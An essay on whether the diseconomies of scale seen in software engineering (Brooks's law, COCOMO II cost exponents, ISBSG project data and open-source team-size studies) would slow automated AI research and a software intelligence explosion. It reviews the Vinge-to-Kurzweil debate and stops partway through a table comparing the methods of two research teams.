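# Do the limits found in software engineering constrain automated AI research?

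## The question and the two arguments behind it

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to develop better AI systems. The leading AI companies already give much of this work to their own models and aim to give them the rest. People disagree about how much faster AI would then improve, and the two sides start from different facts.

One side starts from the number of researchers AI could supply. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing power available to a single leading developer today could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that AI systems reach expert level at research while costing about as much to run as they do now.

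The other argument starts from software engineering, where large programs tend to cost more per line than small ones and large teams often produce less per person. The famous example is Brooks's law, that adding people to a late software project makes it later. A growing program also takes more and more work to maintain. These increases in cost per unit as a project or team grows are called diseconomies of scale. If automated researchers face the same diseconomies, a million of them will achieve far less than a thousand times what a thousand people achieve, and the acceleration that others predict may not last.

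The scaling exponent measures such a pattern. It is the power *b* in the rule that output grows as input to the power *b*. At *b* = 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much. At *b* = 0.5, twice as many produce 1.41 times as much, and a thousand times as many produce about 32 times as much. When *b* is between 0 and 1, each extra researcher adds output, but less than the one before.

### What AI research consists of

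Suppose a researcher suspects that a change in the training method would let a language model learn as much with less computation. The researcher writes the change into the company's codebase, then trains small models with and without it and analyses the results to see whether the gain is real and whether it holds as models get larger. If it does, the company builds the change into its next full training run, which can take three months or more.

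In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, attributes progress in AI to more computing power and better software. "Software" here includes the model's structure, the learning algorithm, the training data, the settings of a training run, and the prompts and tools used with a finished model. Some software improvements take thousands of lines of code, while others require changing only a number in a settings file. This difference matters for any argument that applies lessons from large programs to AI research.

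Automation of AI research can stop partway. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, where AI systems' share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision was much smaller, at 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August. Writing code is evidently only part of the research. AI research would be fully automated if AI systems could do every task in it, from choosing the question to judging the result, without human labour.

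At that point a feedback loop begins. AI researchers find a better algorithm, which lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, who then find the next improvement sooner. If this loop makes progress faster and faster without more chips, the result is a software intelligence explosion. The software loop gets most of the attention because a company can use an improved model almost at once, whereas adding chips takes years of manufacturing and construction.

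Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could slow progress. First, easy discoveries come early, so later ones need more work, and extra researchers may duplicate each other's efforts or struggle to divide the valuable work. Second, experiments need computing power and training needs data. Third, some tasks may resist automation. Fourth, some processes take time, especially long training runs. Forethought treats experiment compute (the computing power that researchers use to test ideas) and the length of training runs as the two major obstacles. Neither list includes the work of keeping a growing codebase functioning, which is a large part of what the argument from software engineering would add.

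### The sceptical argument

Set out as premises, with the evidence that tests each one, the argument runs:

1. *Software work has diseconomies of scale.* Records of human projects bear on this: cost against lines of code, output against the size of the team, faults and upkeep against the size and age of the program.
2. *AI research is software work.* What matters here is how much of the research passes through large shared codebases, and how well AI agents (language models that work through many steps with tools such as a code editor) cope with codebases of that size.
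3. *The diseconomies follow from the work itself and not from human workers.* Experiments with teams of AI agents are the most direct test. If agents that never resign or need a meeting still lose output per head as the team grows, human weakness cannot be the full explanation.
4. *So, as companies add AI researchers and code, acceleration will fade.* Growth models show how large a penalty this conclusion needs, and the speed-ups that evaluators measured inside AI companies in 2026 offer a partial check on it.

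The conclusion does not yet follow. Total output can rise, and even accelerate, while output per researcher falls, if the number of researchers grows fast enough. The sceptic also needs the premise that the penalty is steep enough to outweigh the growth of the workforce.

### The opposing argument

1. *After full automation, better software enlarges the research workforce without hiring and without new chips.* Measured gains in software efficiency bear on this, as does the share of research that AI systems complete unaided.
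2. *A larger workforce produces more, even if less than proportionally more.* The records of human teams and the experiments with agent teams matter again, this time for the value of the exponent. That it lies below 1 is common ground.
3. *Part of the penalty belongs to human teams, and AI researchers would escape it.* Slow communication, the training of newcomers and the loss of knowledge when people leave are the obvious candidates. Testing this means going through the causes one at a time and asking which of them apply to copies of a single model.
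4. *Each gain in software efficiency adds more research capacity than the next gain requires.* Estimates of the returns to research effort, taken from the history of AI and computing, bear on this.
5. *So progress will accelerate after full automation, until some other limit stops it.*

The argument depends mostly on the claim that each improvement in AI software adds more than enough research capacity to produce the next one. Forethought calibrated its model on past rates of software progress and on growth in the number of human researchers. Those rates already reflect whatever the researchers lost to duplicated work and tangled code, so a critic who subtracts the same losses again counts them twice. But the data come from a field that grew gradually to thousands of people. They cannot show what happens when a workforce jumps to millions, and a sceptic can reasonably doubt that the same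 exponent would hold across so large an increase.

### Three meanings of "constrain"

The claim that software engineering's limits would constrain automated research can mean that they lower the level of output, prevent sustained acceleration, or set a hard ceiling on progress.

In an invented example, a company's software efficiency, the amount of AI work it gets from a given stock of chips, doubles every 180 days while humans do the research. Automation then multiplies the research workforce by 100. With no diseconomy, the next doubling would take 1.8 days. With a scaling exponent of 0.5, the pace rises tenfold instead of a hundredfold, and the doubling takes 18 days. The diseconomy removes nine-tenths of the company's potential speed, but its software efficiency still doubles ten times as fast as before.

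Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on how much harder each doubling is than the last. Every doubling lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, which at an exponent of 0.5 raises the pace of research by a factor of 1.41. If each doubling needs 1.2 times as much research as the one before, it takes less time than the last, but if it needs 1.6 times as much, it takes longer.

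| Days needed for each doubling | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each needs 1.2 times the research of the last | 18 | 15 | 13 | 11 | 9 | 8 |
| Each needs 1.6 times the research of the last | 18 | 20 | 23 | 26 | 29 | 33 |
| 1.2 times, with a hard ceiling after the fifth | 18 | 15 | 13 | 11 | 9 | never |

The exponent is 0.5 in every row, but only the middle row lacks acceleration from the start. The diseconomy is the reason, because with an exponent of 1 the pace would double each time, exceeding the factor of 1.6. In the top row, the same diseconomy delays every step but doesn't prevent any of them.

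Although the middle row shows no sustained acceleration, each of its first 19 doublings takes less than the original 180 days. Together they multiply efficiency about 500,000-fold in about three and a half years. (The example leaves out experiment compute and training time, so the dates are not a forecast.) In the bottom row, progress speeds up until it stops completely at 32 times the starting efficiency. An exponent between 0 and 1 does not imply such a ceiling, which needs separate evidence, for instance that programs beyond some complexity cannot work at all. A limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once would cap the pace of progress without stopping it.

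### From Vinge to Kurzweil

The feedback-loop argument is older than the objection. In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, because designing machines is one of those activities. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quoted Good and made the idea widely known. Vinge used "singularity" to mean the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and existing models of the future fail.

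In the same essay, to which people sometimes trace the software objection, Vinge makes a narrower point about when self-aware machines would arrive. Vinge expected that devising the software would be "a tricky process, involving lots of false starts and experimentation", and inferred that such machines would arrive only after hardware had substantially overtaken the brain. The essay also describes a future without a singularity, but there progress in hardware levels off because people cannot automate the complex work of designing it. Software became the central obstacle in a scenario from a later talk, summarised by the Long Now Foundation (2007). In that scenario, which Vinge called the "Age of Failed Dreams", software continues to lag behind hardware.

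*One Half a Manifesto* (Lanier, 2000) gave the argument something like its present shape. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, wrote that "software breaks before it bends". He argued that as a program grows, old code comes to dominate it, and reconciling pieces written in different contexts becomes brutal. His example was a program that indexed the files on a laptop. It had taken about an hour ten years earlier but now ran overnight on a far faster machine, partly because disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to the disks.

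Lanier then asked whether software is unwieldy only because of human error or by its nature, the same question that the sceptic's third premise raises. He leaned towards the second answer without settling the matter. One of his better points is that some failings that seem human might persist if the programmers were not human. Planning ahead to make later programmers' work easier is slow and expensive, so any programmer in a hurry, human or not, has reason to skip it. But Lanier's only support for the claim that the problem is intrinsic was the slowness of biological evolution, and he called that support metaphorical.

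The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the most prominent forecaster of a singularity and one of Lanier's targets, replied the following year in *One Half of an Argument* (Kurzweil, 2001). He denied that complex software must be brittle, pointing to the programs that land aircraft and monitor patients in critical care. He also estimated that productivity in software development doubles about every six years, compared with every year for the price-performance of processors. His evidence was his own experience that teams of three or four now did in a few months what had taken a dozen or more people at least a year 25 years earlier. If four people now did in three months what had taken twelve people twelve months, productivity rose twelvefold, doubling about every seven years, which fits his estimate. But the estimate describes how tools improve over time, and leaves open Lanier's complaint that a larger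 project costs more per unit at any one time.

Another reply has held up better. Kurzweil argued that self-organising methods such as neural networks can make a system more complex without the brittleness of explicitly programmed logic. Today's language models are neural networks, and their abilities come from training rather than hand-written rules. But this reply applies only to the model. The code that prepares the data, runs the training and serves the model is ordinary software, so Lanier's worry still applies to it.

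In 2011 Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen and a colleague, Mark Greaves, renewed the criticism in *MIT Technology Review*. They accepted that hardware was growing more powerful but objected that "it isn't enough to just run today's software faster", in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011). They held that smarter software would first require a scientific understanding of human cognition, and that what they called the complexity brake would slow progress towards it. According to extracts in the online argument map *Existential risk from AI*, the brake is that deeper study of natural systems tends to require ever more specialised knowledge and ever more complicated theories.

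Despite its name, the complexity brake concerns the difficulty of science, above all brain science, rather than the effort that large codebases require. In *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, the forecasting project AI Impacts broke the article into premises and judged that it gave too little support to evaluate its central claims about the pace of progress. One premise, that advanced AI requires a deep theory of cognition, now looks wrong, because language models came to write most of the code at leading AI companies without one. The more general idea, that each level of understanding takes more effort than the last, appears in modern growth models as diminishing returns.

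Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen had ignored the arguments of his 2005 book. He argued that a trend can outlive any one technology, as computing outlived the vacuum tube, because researchers are driven to develop a new method when the current one nears its end. He also argued that the brain must be simpler than it looks, since the genome that specifies it contains only tens of millions of bytes of design information. Neither argument addresses the effort of coordinating a large software project.

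*Complexity is the ceiling* (2026), an opinion piece in The Next Web by an engineer who leads AI work at a legal-research company, presents a current version of the sceptical view. It draws on Brooks's 1987 distinction between the accidental difficulty of programming, which tools can remove, and the essential difficulty of working out what a system must do and designing a structure that lasts. It argues that AI has made code easy to write, but that understanding a system and changing it safely are still hard, so the system's complexity limits how much of it anyone can delegate to a machine.

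The author says that cleaner design raises the "ceiling" in the title, so it is not a hard limit. The piece is also about ordinary commercial codebases, where engineers still supply the design and review that models cannot yet do. Full automation of AI research would by definition include that work, so the argument is more relevant to how soon full automation arrives than to how fast progress would be afterwards.

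## How the cost of software grows with the size of the code

Most of the evidence that large programs cost more per line comes from cost estimation, the branch of software engineering that tries to predict how much work a program will take before anyone writes it. Estimators collect records of finished projects, each with a size and an amount of work, and plot one against the other on logarithmic scales, where each step along an axis multiplies the value by ten. The projects usually form a rough band. A straight line through that band corresponds to the rule

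effort = A × size^E

The constant A sets the general level of work, and E is the slope of the line. When E is 1, doubling the size of a program doubles the work. When E is above 1, the work more than doubles, which is a diseconomy of scale, and when E is below 1, it less than doubles. The scaling exponent *b* is 1/E, because E describes how work grows with the amount of code, while *b* describes how output grows with the amount of work.

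### The COCOMO II equation

The software engineer Barry Boehm published the best-known model of this kind in 1981 under the name COCOMO, short for Constructive Cost Model. Its successor is COCOMO II, which Boehm's group at the University of Southern California set out in the USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000). With size in thousands of lines and effort in months of one person's work, A is 2.94 and

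E = 0.91 + 0.01 × (sum of five scale factors)

The estimator rates the project on each factor. The best rating scores 0 on all of them, and worse ratings score more.

| Scale factor | What it measures | Middle rating | Worst rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedentedness | How much the program resembles earlier ones | 3.72 | 6.20 |
| Flexibility | How loosely the program must follow fixed requirements and interfaces | 3.04 | 5.07 |
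| Architecture and risk resolution | How far the team has settled the design and dealt with known risks | 4.24 | 7.07 |
| Team cohesion | How well developers, customers and users work together | 3.29 | 5.48 |
| Process maturity | How disciplined the organisation's way of working is | 4.68 | 7.80 |
| Sum | | 18.97 | 31.62 |
| Resulting E | | 1.10 | 1.23 |

With the best rating on every factor, E is 0.91, a mild economy of scale. The full equation also multiplies the result by ratings for cost drivers, which all equal 1 for an average project. The group calibrated the constants to 161 projects.

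The scale factor ratings matter a good deal even at moderate sizes. For a program of 100,000 lines, the equation gives 194 person-months with the best ratings and 832 with the worst. Effort per line is proportional to size to the power E − 1, so making a program 1,000 times larger multiplies the effort per line by 1,000^(E − 1). At E = 1.10, that is 1,000^0.10, or about 2.

| E | Cost per line, program 10 times larger | Cost per line, program 1,000 times larger | Code from 1,000 times the work |
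|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 (best ratings) | × 0.8 | × 0.5 | × 1,980 |
| 1.00 | × 1 | × 1 | × 1,000 |
| 1.10 (middle ratings) | × 1.3 | × 2.0 | × 530 |
| 1.23 (worst ratings) | × 1.7 | × 4.8 | × 280 |

These are gentle penalties. Even a project with the worst rating on every factor gets about 280 times as much code from a thousand times the work, against 32 times at the scaling exponent of 0.5 used in the previous section. (The equation counts total work. Crowding that work into a short time by using more people is a separate matter, and probably a more expensive one.)

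The equation also sets no limit on the size of a program. This is only weak evidence that no limit exists, because a power law never gives an infinite cost at a finite size, whatever data it is fitted to. A good fit to ordinary programs is therefore compatible with a limit on enormous ones, but gives no reason to expect one.

### Whether the diseconomy exists

Boehm's original model was based on 63 projects and used exponents of 1.05, 1.12 or 1.20, depending on the type of project. All three imply a diseconomy of scale. An earlier form of COCOMO II also implied one, because the exponent in the *COCOMO Reference Manual* starts from 1.01. The 2000 version lowered that starting value to 0.91 to allow for economies of scale in well-run, familiar projects.

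Other researchers had been finding such economies for years. Walston and Felix's fit to IBM projects, reproduced on the teaching page *COCOMO*, has an exponent of 0.91. *Explaining the Cost of European Space and Military Projects* (Briand, El Emam and Wieczorek, 1998) also found economies in 64 projects from the European Space Agency's database. It reports that Barbara Kitchenham, a specialist in software measurement, had earlier examined 12 data sets and found that most of the exponents did not differ significantly from 1. Paul Below's *Productivity and Size* reports that in the records of Quantitative Software Management, a firm that sells estimation tools, output per unit of effort rises with project size up to about a million lines.

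However, Duarte's review of 99 publications found that project size significantly reduces productivity, according to Gut and Goldman (2024) in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*. Practitioners tend to agree with Duarte. In *Interpretation problems related to the use of regression models*, Jørgensen and Kitchenham looked informally through planning advice on the internet and found several signs of a belief in diseconomies of scale and none of a belief in economies of scale. One common argument is that programmers write code at much the same rate in large projects as in small ones, but that management, testing and other non-coding work take up a larger share of the total as projects grow.

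The published exponents vary widely. Jørgensen and Kitchenham cite a survey of 12 studies whose exponents ranged from 0.66 to 1.49, with eight below 1. *Uncertainty in data causes inconsistent models to be fitted* (2016), a post on the software measurement blog Shape of Code, gives a similar range of 0.6 to 1.5 for 40 years of such studies. With an exponent of 1.49, each line would cost about 30 times as much in a program 1,000 times larger.

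In *Scale Economies in New Software Development*, Banker and Kemerer (1989) tried to reconcile the two camps by dropping the assumption that one exponent holds at every size. They used data envelopment analysis, which draws a boundary through the most productive projects and compares the rest with it, to estimate the size at which productivity peaks. Projects show economies of scale up to that size, for instance because a larger project spreads the fixed cost of setting up tools and standards over more code, and diseconomies beyond it. The most productive size varied widely between settings. Briand and colleagues, who count nine data sets, add that Banker and Kemerer considered the usual power law too limited to describe the relationship between size and cost.

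If this is right, an average exponent may not hold for huge programs, because a data set made up mostly of small projects could yield an exponent near or below 1 even if costs rose steeply with size among the largest projects.

The title of Kitchenham (2002), *The question of scale economies in software*, ends with "why cannot researchers agree?" The later paper with Magne Jørgensen gives a detailed answer, and much of it concerns how researchers fit the line. Ordinary regression assumes that size is known exactly and that all the scatter is in effort. But size always contains some error, and random errors spread the projects out sideways and flatten the fitted line, which lowers E. Predicting size from effort instead has the opposite bias and makes E too high. With perfect data the two methods would agree. In practice the first method's estimate of E equals the second's multiplied by r²,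 where r is the correlation between the logarithms of size and effort.

Jørgensen and Kitchenham illustrated the problem by simulating 3,000 projects in which effort was exactly proportional to size, so the true exponent was 1, and then adding random errors of about 10% to both quantities. Predicting effort from size, the usual method, gave an exponent of 0.80, which looked like a strong economy of scale. Predicting size from effort gave 1.25, which looked like a strong diseconomy. They also ran both regressions on ten sets of real projects. The usual method never produced a significant diseconomy, and the reverse method never produced a significant economy. One data set showed a significant economy with the usual method and a significant diseconomy with the reverse.

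Nearly everyone uses the first method, so the many findings of economies of scale are partly an artefact. COCOMO II also predicts effort from size, and errors in its size data would tend to make its exponent too low. This doesn't establish a diseconomy, because other flaws can push the estimate either way. Jørgensen and Kitchenham advise against inferring economies of scale from these exponents at all. They would prefer controlled experiments, which are only practical for small programs, or close study of how people spend their time on large and small projects. They could not find a good study of even the basic question of whether management takes a larger share of the work in larger projects.

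### The ISBSG database

The largest public test uses project records that companies voluntarily submit to the International Software Benchmarking Standards Group (ISBSG), a non-profit organisation. Most analyses of this data measure size in function points, which count what a program does for its users, such as accepting inputs, producing outputs and keeping files, with each item weighted for complexity.

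ISBSG's *The Impact of Team Size and Software Size on Project Delivery Rate* (2010) analysed 1,681 projects and found that hours per function point rose with team size but fell with software size. For 508 of these projects, ISBSG could adjust for programming language and type of computer. Among projects with teams of nine or more, the median project of up to 200 function points took 11 more hours per function point than the norm, and the median project of over 1,000 function points took about 5 fewer.

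There are two reasons to doubt this apparent economy of scale. First, Jørgensen and Kitchenham point out that sorting projects into size bands does not remove the effect of measurement error. If someone undercounts a project's size, the project lands in a low band, where its hours per function point look too high. Second, the comparison holds team size roughly constant, but large programs usually need large teams. The USC Center for Software Engineering attributes diseconomies of scale mainly to communication among more people and the work of fitting the parts of a large system together. Comparing only teams of similar size hides much of the effect of communication.

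Lavazza, Morasca and Tosi (2018), in *An Empirical Study on the Factors Affecting Software Development Productivity*, used a later release of the database, with 989 new programs and 1,570 enhancements to existing ones. They fitted effort to size by regression on the logarithms. Neither group as a whole yielded a statistically significant model. They then divided the projects by language, business area, architecture and use of development tools, and kept the models in which size explained at least half the variation in effort. These are some of the results:

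| Group | Exponent | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| New programs in Java | 0.77 | 0.66–0.88 |
| New programs in Visual Basic | 0.88 | 0.78–0.98 |
| New programs in C++ | 0.96 | 0.66–1.27 |
| New programs in C | 1.03 | 0.84–1.23 |
| Enhancements to client-server systems | 0.82 | 0.75–0.90 |
| Enhancements in PL/I, an old mainframe language | 1.19 | 1.03–1.35 |

Of the 20 models they report, five show an economy of scale with 95% confidence, only the PL/I model shows a diseconomy, and the other 14 are consistent with no scale effect. All 20 predict effort from size, so they share the downward bias. A true exponent of exactly 1 or somewhat above 1 would fit these results reasonably well. For program size, the evidence for the first premise of the sceptical argument is therefore weaker than the premise's reputation suggests.

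### What the records cannot show

Lines of code are a poor measure of output. COCOMO II's conversion table equates one function point with 128 lines of C, 53 of Java or 29 of Visual Basic, so the same program can be four times as long in one language as in another. Even within a language, a programmer who replaces three copies of a routine with one improves the program but makes the project look less productive. Defining a line is also difficult, according to the manual, which counts logical statements instead of lines on a page.

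Size is even harder to measure when a machine writes the code. When a tool generates source code, COCOMO II counts the instructions given to the tool, not the generated lines. A program that a language model wrote from a page of instructions is therefore tiny if the model counts as such a tool, but may be huge if it doesn't, even though it took very little human work. The data from the 161 projects don't show which count to use.

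Function points avoid some of these problems but have others. Jørgensen and Kitchenham cite an experiment in which pairs of people counting the same software differed by a median of 12%. Lavazza and colleagues note that function points measure only a program's functions, leaving out qualities such as security and reliability. By the same logic, halving the computation needed to train a model would add no function points, although AI researchers want such results.

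The records also leave out most failures. ISBSG's analysis covers completed projects, and Lavazza and colleagues suspect that well-organised projects are more likely to report their data. If large projects fail more often than small ones, as many practitioners believe, data from completed projects understate how much cost grows with size. A hard limit on complexity would be especially difficult to detect, because projects that hit it would never have entered the database.

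Trimming the data can distort the exponent too. In their simulation, Jørgensen and Kitchenham removed the quarter of projects that had taken the least effort, and the exponent fell from 0.79 to 0.55. When they also removed the quarter that had taken the most, it fell to 0.32, though the true exponent was 1. ISBSG's 2010 analysis excluded extreme outliers and kept only projects that took between 0.65 and 80 hours per function point. Such rules can discard the large projects whose costs ran out of control.

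Large projects may also last longer than small ones, use different languages or have to meet stricter standards, and a regression on size alone attributes the effects of all these differences to size. In one Canadian data set, Jørgensen and Kitchenham found an exponent of 0.94, which dropped to 0.71 once they controlled for project duration. Adding another variable might have raised it again.

For AI research, the most important gap in these records may be that they mostly relate a project's cost to the amount of software in that project. An AI researcher usually makes a small change to a large existing codebase, and wants to know whether the same change costs more as the codebase grows. The ISBSG database can't answer this because, as Lavazza and colleagues explain, it does not record the full size of the programs that its enhancement projects altered. The question belongs with the evidence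 on faults and maintenance.

### Where extrapolation begins

Data are scarce for programs of around a million lines or more. The manual's graph of effort against size stops at about that size, which it labels "very large". According to Below, the sample above a million lines is too small to be definitive. The largest new program in Lavazza and colleagues' data had 7,400 function points, which is about 390,000 lines of Java or 950,000 of C by COCOMO II's conversion table. The median was 322 function points. In ISBSG's adjusted sample, only 35 of the 508 projects exceeded 1,000 function points.

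The growth that people expect from automated research extends far beyond this range. If code grew in proportion to a thousandfold increase in researchers, a codebase of a million lines would grow to a billion. A million lines is clearly not a limit, since human programmers have already gone some way past the fitted range with the Linux kernel, which has more than 30 million lines. But the estimated cost per line at these sizes depends heavily on which curve one extends.

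Hu, whose work Briand and colleagues discuss, compared four curves on nine data sets and judged a quadratic the most plausible. In a quadratic, one part of the cost grows with size and another with the square of size. Briand and colleagues were rightly unconvinced, because Hu had not checked for outliers and had pooled data sets that measured size and effort differently. In their own data, they found both a straight line and a power law plausible. Still, a quadratic can be hard to distinguish from a power law over the range of sizes used to fit them. For example, if a quadratic and a power law with E = 1.10 both made each line 26% more expensive as a program grew from 100,000 lines to a million, it would be hard to tell them apart with real data as scattered as these.

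| Growth beyond a million lines | Cost per line, power law | Cost per line, quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times | × 1.2 | × 2.6 |
| 1,000 times | × 2.0 | × 230 |

The first row assumes that a program grows eightfold, the same factor by which the code merged at Anthropic rose. At that size the choice of curve matters, but the effort would be bearable on either one. At a thousandfold, the two curves differ by a factor of more than 100. On the quadratic curve, effort eventually grows as the square of size, which corresponds to a scaling exponent of 0.5. That would be a heavy penalty, but it would not impose a hard limit.

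Code need not grow as fast as research, however, since some improvements add almost none and researchers can delete code from failed experiments. They can also keep programs separate. COCOMO II applies its scale factors to a project as a whole, so at E = 1.10 ten independent programs of 100,000 lines together take about a fifth less effort than a single program of a million lines. The saving shrinks if the ten have to work together, because someone must then design, test and maintain the connections between them.

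## How output changes with the size of the team

A program that takes 400 person-months could occupy 4 people for 100 months or 100 people for 4 months. The cost records in the previous section mostly relate total work to total code, so they provide little evidence about how these two arrangements differ. The difference matters for automated research because a company that could suddenly run a thousand times as many researchers would want them all working at once.

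### Brooks's law

Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. He called this law a deliberate oversimplification. It applies when the project is already late, so that newcomers have little time to become useful, and when they need training, which takes up the time of people who already know the program. It also matters whether the remaining work can be divided, since some steps must be done in order regardless of how many people are available.

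In an invented example, a manager adds five developers to a team of ten. For two months the newcomers produce nothing and each takes up half of an experienced colleague's time, so the team does the work of 7.5 people. After that it does the work of 15.

| Work left for the original ten | Months to finish with ten | Months to finish after adding five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 3 months | 3.0 | 3.0 |
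| 6 months | 6.0 | 5.0 |

Here the extra people delay the project only if less than three months of work remain. Longer training would raise that threshold, and if the remaining steps had to be done in sequence, the extra people would never help.

Brooks's law therefore describes the months just after a team grows. Whether a large team produces less per person than a small one, once everybody knows the program, is a separate question. Psychologists call this drop in output per person the Ringelmann effect, after the French agricultural engineer Maximilien Ringelmann, who reported in 1913 that people pulling on a rope together each pulled less hard as the group grew. He blamed mainly the difficulty of coordinating. Later psychologists added that people make less effort when nobody can tell who did what. Papers on software often treat Brooks's law and the Ringelmann effect as the same thing,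 although most of their data concern only the Ringelmann effect.

### How many people have to talk to each other

Brooks's other argument was that the number of possible communication channels grows faster than the team. A team of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 channels, one for each pair. Ten people have 45 channels and 100 people have 4,950, which is 110 times as many.

If every pair of colleagues had to communicate regularly, adding people to a team would eventually reduce the time it spends working. Suppose each pair must spend half an hour of a 40-hour week keeping each other informed. In a team of ten, each person talks for 4.5 hours and works for 35.5. The team's total working time peaks at about 40 members, who each spend about half the week talking. Beyond that size, each new member reduces the total, and at 81 members nobody has any time left to work.

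Lera and Sornette (2019), in *A Theory of Discrete Hierarchies as Optimal Cost-Adjusted Productivity Organisations*, describe such a team with the formula

output = μN^β − λN²

where N is the number of people, μ sets how much they produce, β describes how their joint production grows with their number, and λ is the cost of coordination. As long as β is below 2, output peaks at some team size and then falls. Lera and Sornette point out that real firms and countries do not behave like this. Their output grows roughly in proportion to the number of people, because most of those people never deal with one another directly.

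The formula n(n − 1)/2 is thus an upper limit on the number of channels between pairs. An organisation can stay far below it by dividing people into groups that communicate through representatives. With one layer of groups, Lera and Sornette calculate, the lowest possible coordination cost grows as N^(4/3) instead of N². With many layers, it grows almost in proportion to N. The effect is easy to see with groups of ten, in which one person from each group also belongs to a group of ten representatives, and so on upwards:

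| People | Channels if everyone talks to everyone | Channels with groups of ten at every level |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 45 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 495 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 4,995 |
| 1,000,000 | about 500 billion | about 5 million |

The right-hand column shows about five channels per person at every size. This arithmetic makes hierarchy look better than it is, because it leaves out the delay and distortion as messages pass through several levels, and the load on the representatives. It also assumes that people in different groups seldom need to consult each other, which depends on the design of the program. Programmers try to achieve this by dividing the program into modules, which other parts use only through a fixed interface, so that a developer can change the inside of one without consulting the people who work on the rest. Where changes to one module keep breaking another, the developers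 of the two modules need the direct channels that the hierarchy removed.

Real teams do seem to use only a small part of the possible network. Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, examined 201 open-source projects and counted how many other people's code each developer edited. The average rose with team size up to about 50 developers and then levelled off. If each developer has a stable number of partners, the number of links grows only in proportion to the team. (Editing someone's code is an imperfect sign of having to talk to them.)

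### Opposite findings from the same kind of data

Open-source projects publish their code and its history, so they offer far more data on team size than companies do. Many use GitHub, a website that stores the code and a record of every commit, which is a saved set of changes with its author and date. Two research teams at ETH Zurich studied such records and reached opposite conclusions.

*How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum of its Parts?* (Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi, 2014) compared the number of commits with the number of active developers in five-day windows across the histories of 164 projects. On average, commits grew as the number of active developers to the power 4/3, so twice as many developers made about 2.5 times as many commits. The effect was strongest in small projects, with no more than 30 to 40 developers in total. A later defence of the result, *Aristotle vs.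 Ringelmann* (Maillart and Sornette, 2019), put the limit at 30 to 50 people working at the same time.

Ingo Scholtes and colleagues replied in 2016 with a study of 58 popular projects, with more than 30,000 developers and 580,000 commits in total. They defined a team as everyone who had made a commit in the past 295 days, because developers inactive for longer had less than a 10% chance of returning. They measured weekly output both in commits and in edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turns the old code into the new. According to Maillart and Sornette's summary, commits per active developer fell as team size to the power −0.24, and the amount of edited code per active developer as team size to the power −0.36.

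If output per person scales as team size to the power −0.24, the scaling exponent *b* for total output is 0.76. Each member of a team ten times as large then produces 58% as much as before, and the whole team produces 5.8 times as much. If *b* is 4/3, or about 1.33, a team ten times as large produces 21.5 times as much.

But the figure of 5.8 depends on the assumption that the same share of the team is active each week at every team size. Scholtes and colleagues measured team size over 295 days but divided each week's output by the number of people active that week. When they divided by the whole team, commits per member scaled as team size to the power −0.75 and edited code per member as team size to the power −0.86. At those rates, a team ten times as large makes only 1.8 times as many commits and edits 1.4 times as much code.

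These steeper figures don't isolate the effect of coordination, because output per member also falls when a project gains occasional helpers. For example, a project might have ten regular developers who each make five commits a week. If it becomes popular and 90 occasional helpers each contribute one commit over 295 days, the team becomes ten times larger, but its weekly output rises only from 50 commits to about 52. Commits per member fall by 90%, even though the regular developers work exactly as well as before. Commits per active developer also fall, from 5 to about 4.3, so occasional helpers may explain part of the milder exponent too.

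Sornette and colleagues' finding has a different weakness. They estimated each exponent from five-day windows within a 250-day period, so they were comparing busy and quiet weeks in the same project. An approaching release could bring in more developers and make each one work harder. The exponent would then exceed 1 even if the developers did not make each other more productive, and it would be a poor guide to how output changes when a project recruits.

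Sornette and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that commits trigger further commits, as when someone fixes a fault in a colleague's change. The other is statistical and doesn't require cooperation. In many projects a few people do most of the work, and the share of developers who make more than *r* commits falls roughly as 1/r^μ. If μ is below 1, the largest contribution to expect in a group of *c* people grows as c^(1/μ), which is faster than the group itself, and it dominates the total. A larger group then produces more per person because it is more likely to include someone exceptionally productive.

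For the Apache web server, one of their main examples, they estimated μ at 0.92. That implies an exponent of about 1.1 for total output, but they measured 1.5, so exceptional individuals can explain only part of the effect there.

### Who was right

In the dispute that followed, Maillart and Sornette objected that Scholtes and colleagues had looked only at projects with more than 50 active developers, where coordination is hardest. They also objected that the definition of a team left out one-time contributors, who they said had made 40% of all contributions. That figure cannot be right, because even if all of the roughly 30,000 developers had made one commit each, those commits would be only about 5% of the total. The 40% is probably the share of developers who contributed only once.

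Maillart and Sornette's argument about commits as a measure was stronger. Scholtes and colleagues had argued that, because each active developer makes at least one commit, the total must grow at least in proportion to the number of developers. Maillart and Sornette gave a counterexample in which the busiest developer makes 10 commits, the second about 7, the third about 6, and so on, with the number falling slowly. Five such developers make 32 commits and 25 make 86, so five times as many people make only 2.7 times as many commits, even though everyone makes at least two.

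Both sides had suggested that the choice of projects explained the disagreement. Gut and Goldman tested this by running each team's method on both sets of projects. They then removed one source of bias from each method and ran it again. The table gives the number of projects in which output grew faster than the team:

| Method | Projects chosen by Sornette and colleagues | Projects chosen by Scholtes and colleagues |
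|---|---|---|
| Sornette and colleagues | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
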